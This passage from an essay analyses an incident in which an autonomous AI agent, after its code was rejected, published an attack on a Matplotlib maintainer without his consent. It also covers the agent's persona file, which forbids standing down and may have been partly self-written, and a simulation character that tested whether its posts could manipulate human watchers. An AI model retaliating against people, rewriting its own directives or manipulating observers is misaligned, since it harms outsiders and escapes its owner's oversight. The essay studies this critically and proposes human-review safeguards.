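One sentence in the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests the owner left out a "not". The owner denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared.

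The personality file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes an instruction not to stand down if it is right. It also contains a crudely worded ban on cruelty and a ban on leaking private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." The agent is invited to update the file as it learns who it is. The owner doesn't know when the line about not standing down was added, so the agent may have written part of the persona it was acting on.

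Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it. The posts appeared too quickly for a person to have done the research by hand, and the agent was active for 59 hours without a break. But the owner could have sent it instructions at any time, and no outsider has seen a full record of its activity. These are the estimates of one person, who was the target of the attack, but he also gives the evidence against his preferred explanation.

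Even if he is right, the attack was only partly the agent's doing. The owner supplied the timers, the website and the permission to answer without asking. The agent, on this account, chose the person to attack and what to say about him. A game designer and a villain share responsibility in much the same way, because the designer provides the weapon and lets the model decide when to use it.

The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a site meant for posts by AI agents, and may have absorbed ideas there. Moltbook is poor evidence of what agents do by themselves. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that 54% of the site's activity came from humans posing as bots, and it isn't clear whether those humans wrote the posts or only prompted their agents.

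### People who never agreed to take part

No person lost a home when Flora burned down Kade's. Someone who spends an evening playing with a cruel miller has chosen the game, knows that the miller is fictional and can switch him off. Shambaugh had none of these protections. His only connection to the character was that it had sent him some code, and he could not steer or stop it. He had to ask an anonymous stranger to shut it down, and the stranger did not come forward until six days after the attack.

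Matplotlib's limit kept the agent's code out. But a maintainer can control only what enters his own project, and the agent could still post on its blog. A limit on one kind of action protects outsiders only if the character has no other way to reach them.

Whether a character should act also depends on how the action affects outsiders. Horvitz's rule weighs an action's value to the user. The owner of MJ Rathbun may have found the attack interesting, as part of what the statement calls a social experiment, but the rule leaves out the harm to the person attacked. It would have to include outsiders' losses, which the character can estimate only poorly because it knows so little about them.

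Mistakes are also harder to undo. A studio can restore a saved game, but the attack on Shambaugh stayed online after the apology. Other people also build on what a character publishes. Shambaugh writes in another post on The Shamblog that an Ars Technica reporter covering the story used AI to fabricate quotes.

Even a closed simulation can reach people outside it. Emergence World's characters could use the internet, and the company reports that Mira began testing whether its billboard posts could manipulate the humans watching. Those observers had chosen to watch, but if a character's posts appear on the public web, readers may not know that they are part of an experiment.

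An owner who wants such an agent to keep its initiative could let it look for bugs, write code and draft posts freely, but have code hold anything that names an outside person until a human has read it. Reading each draft would take the owner a few minutes. This check only helps if the owner reads carefully, and one who answers every question with "you respond" would probably approve drafts with as little attention. The code could therefore block some acts outright, such as publishing a post about anyone who has just turned the agent down.
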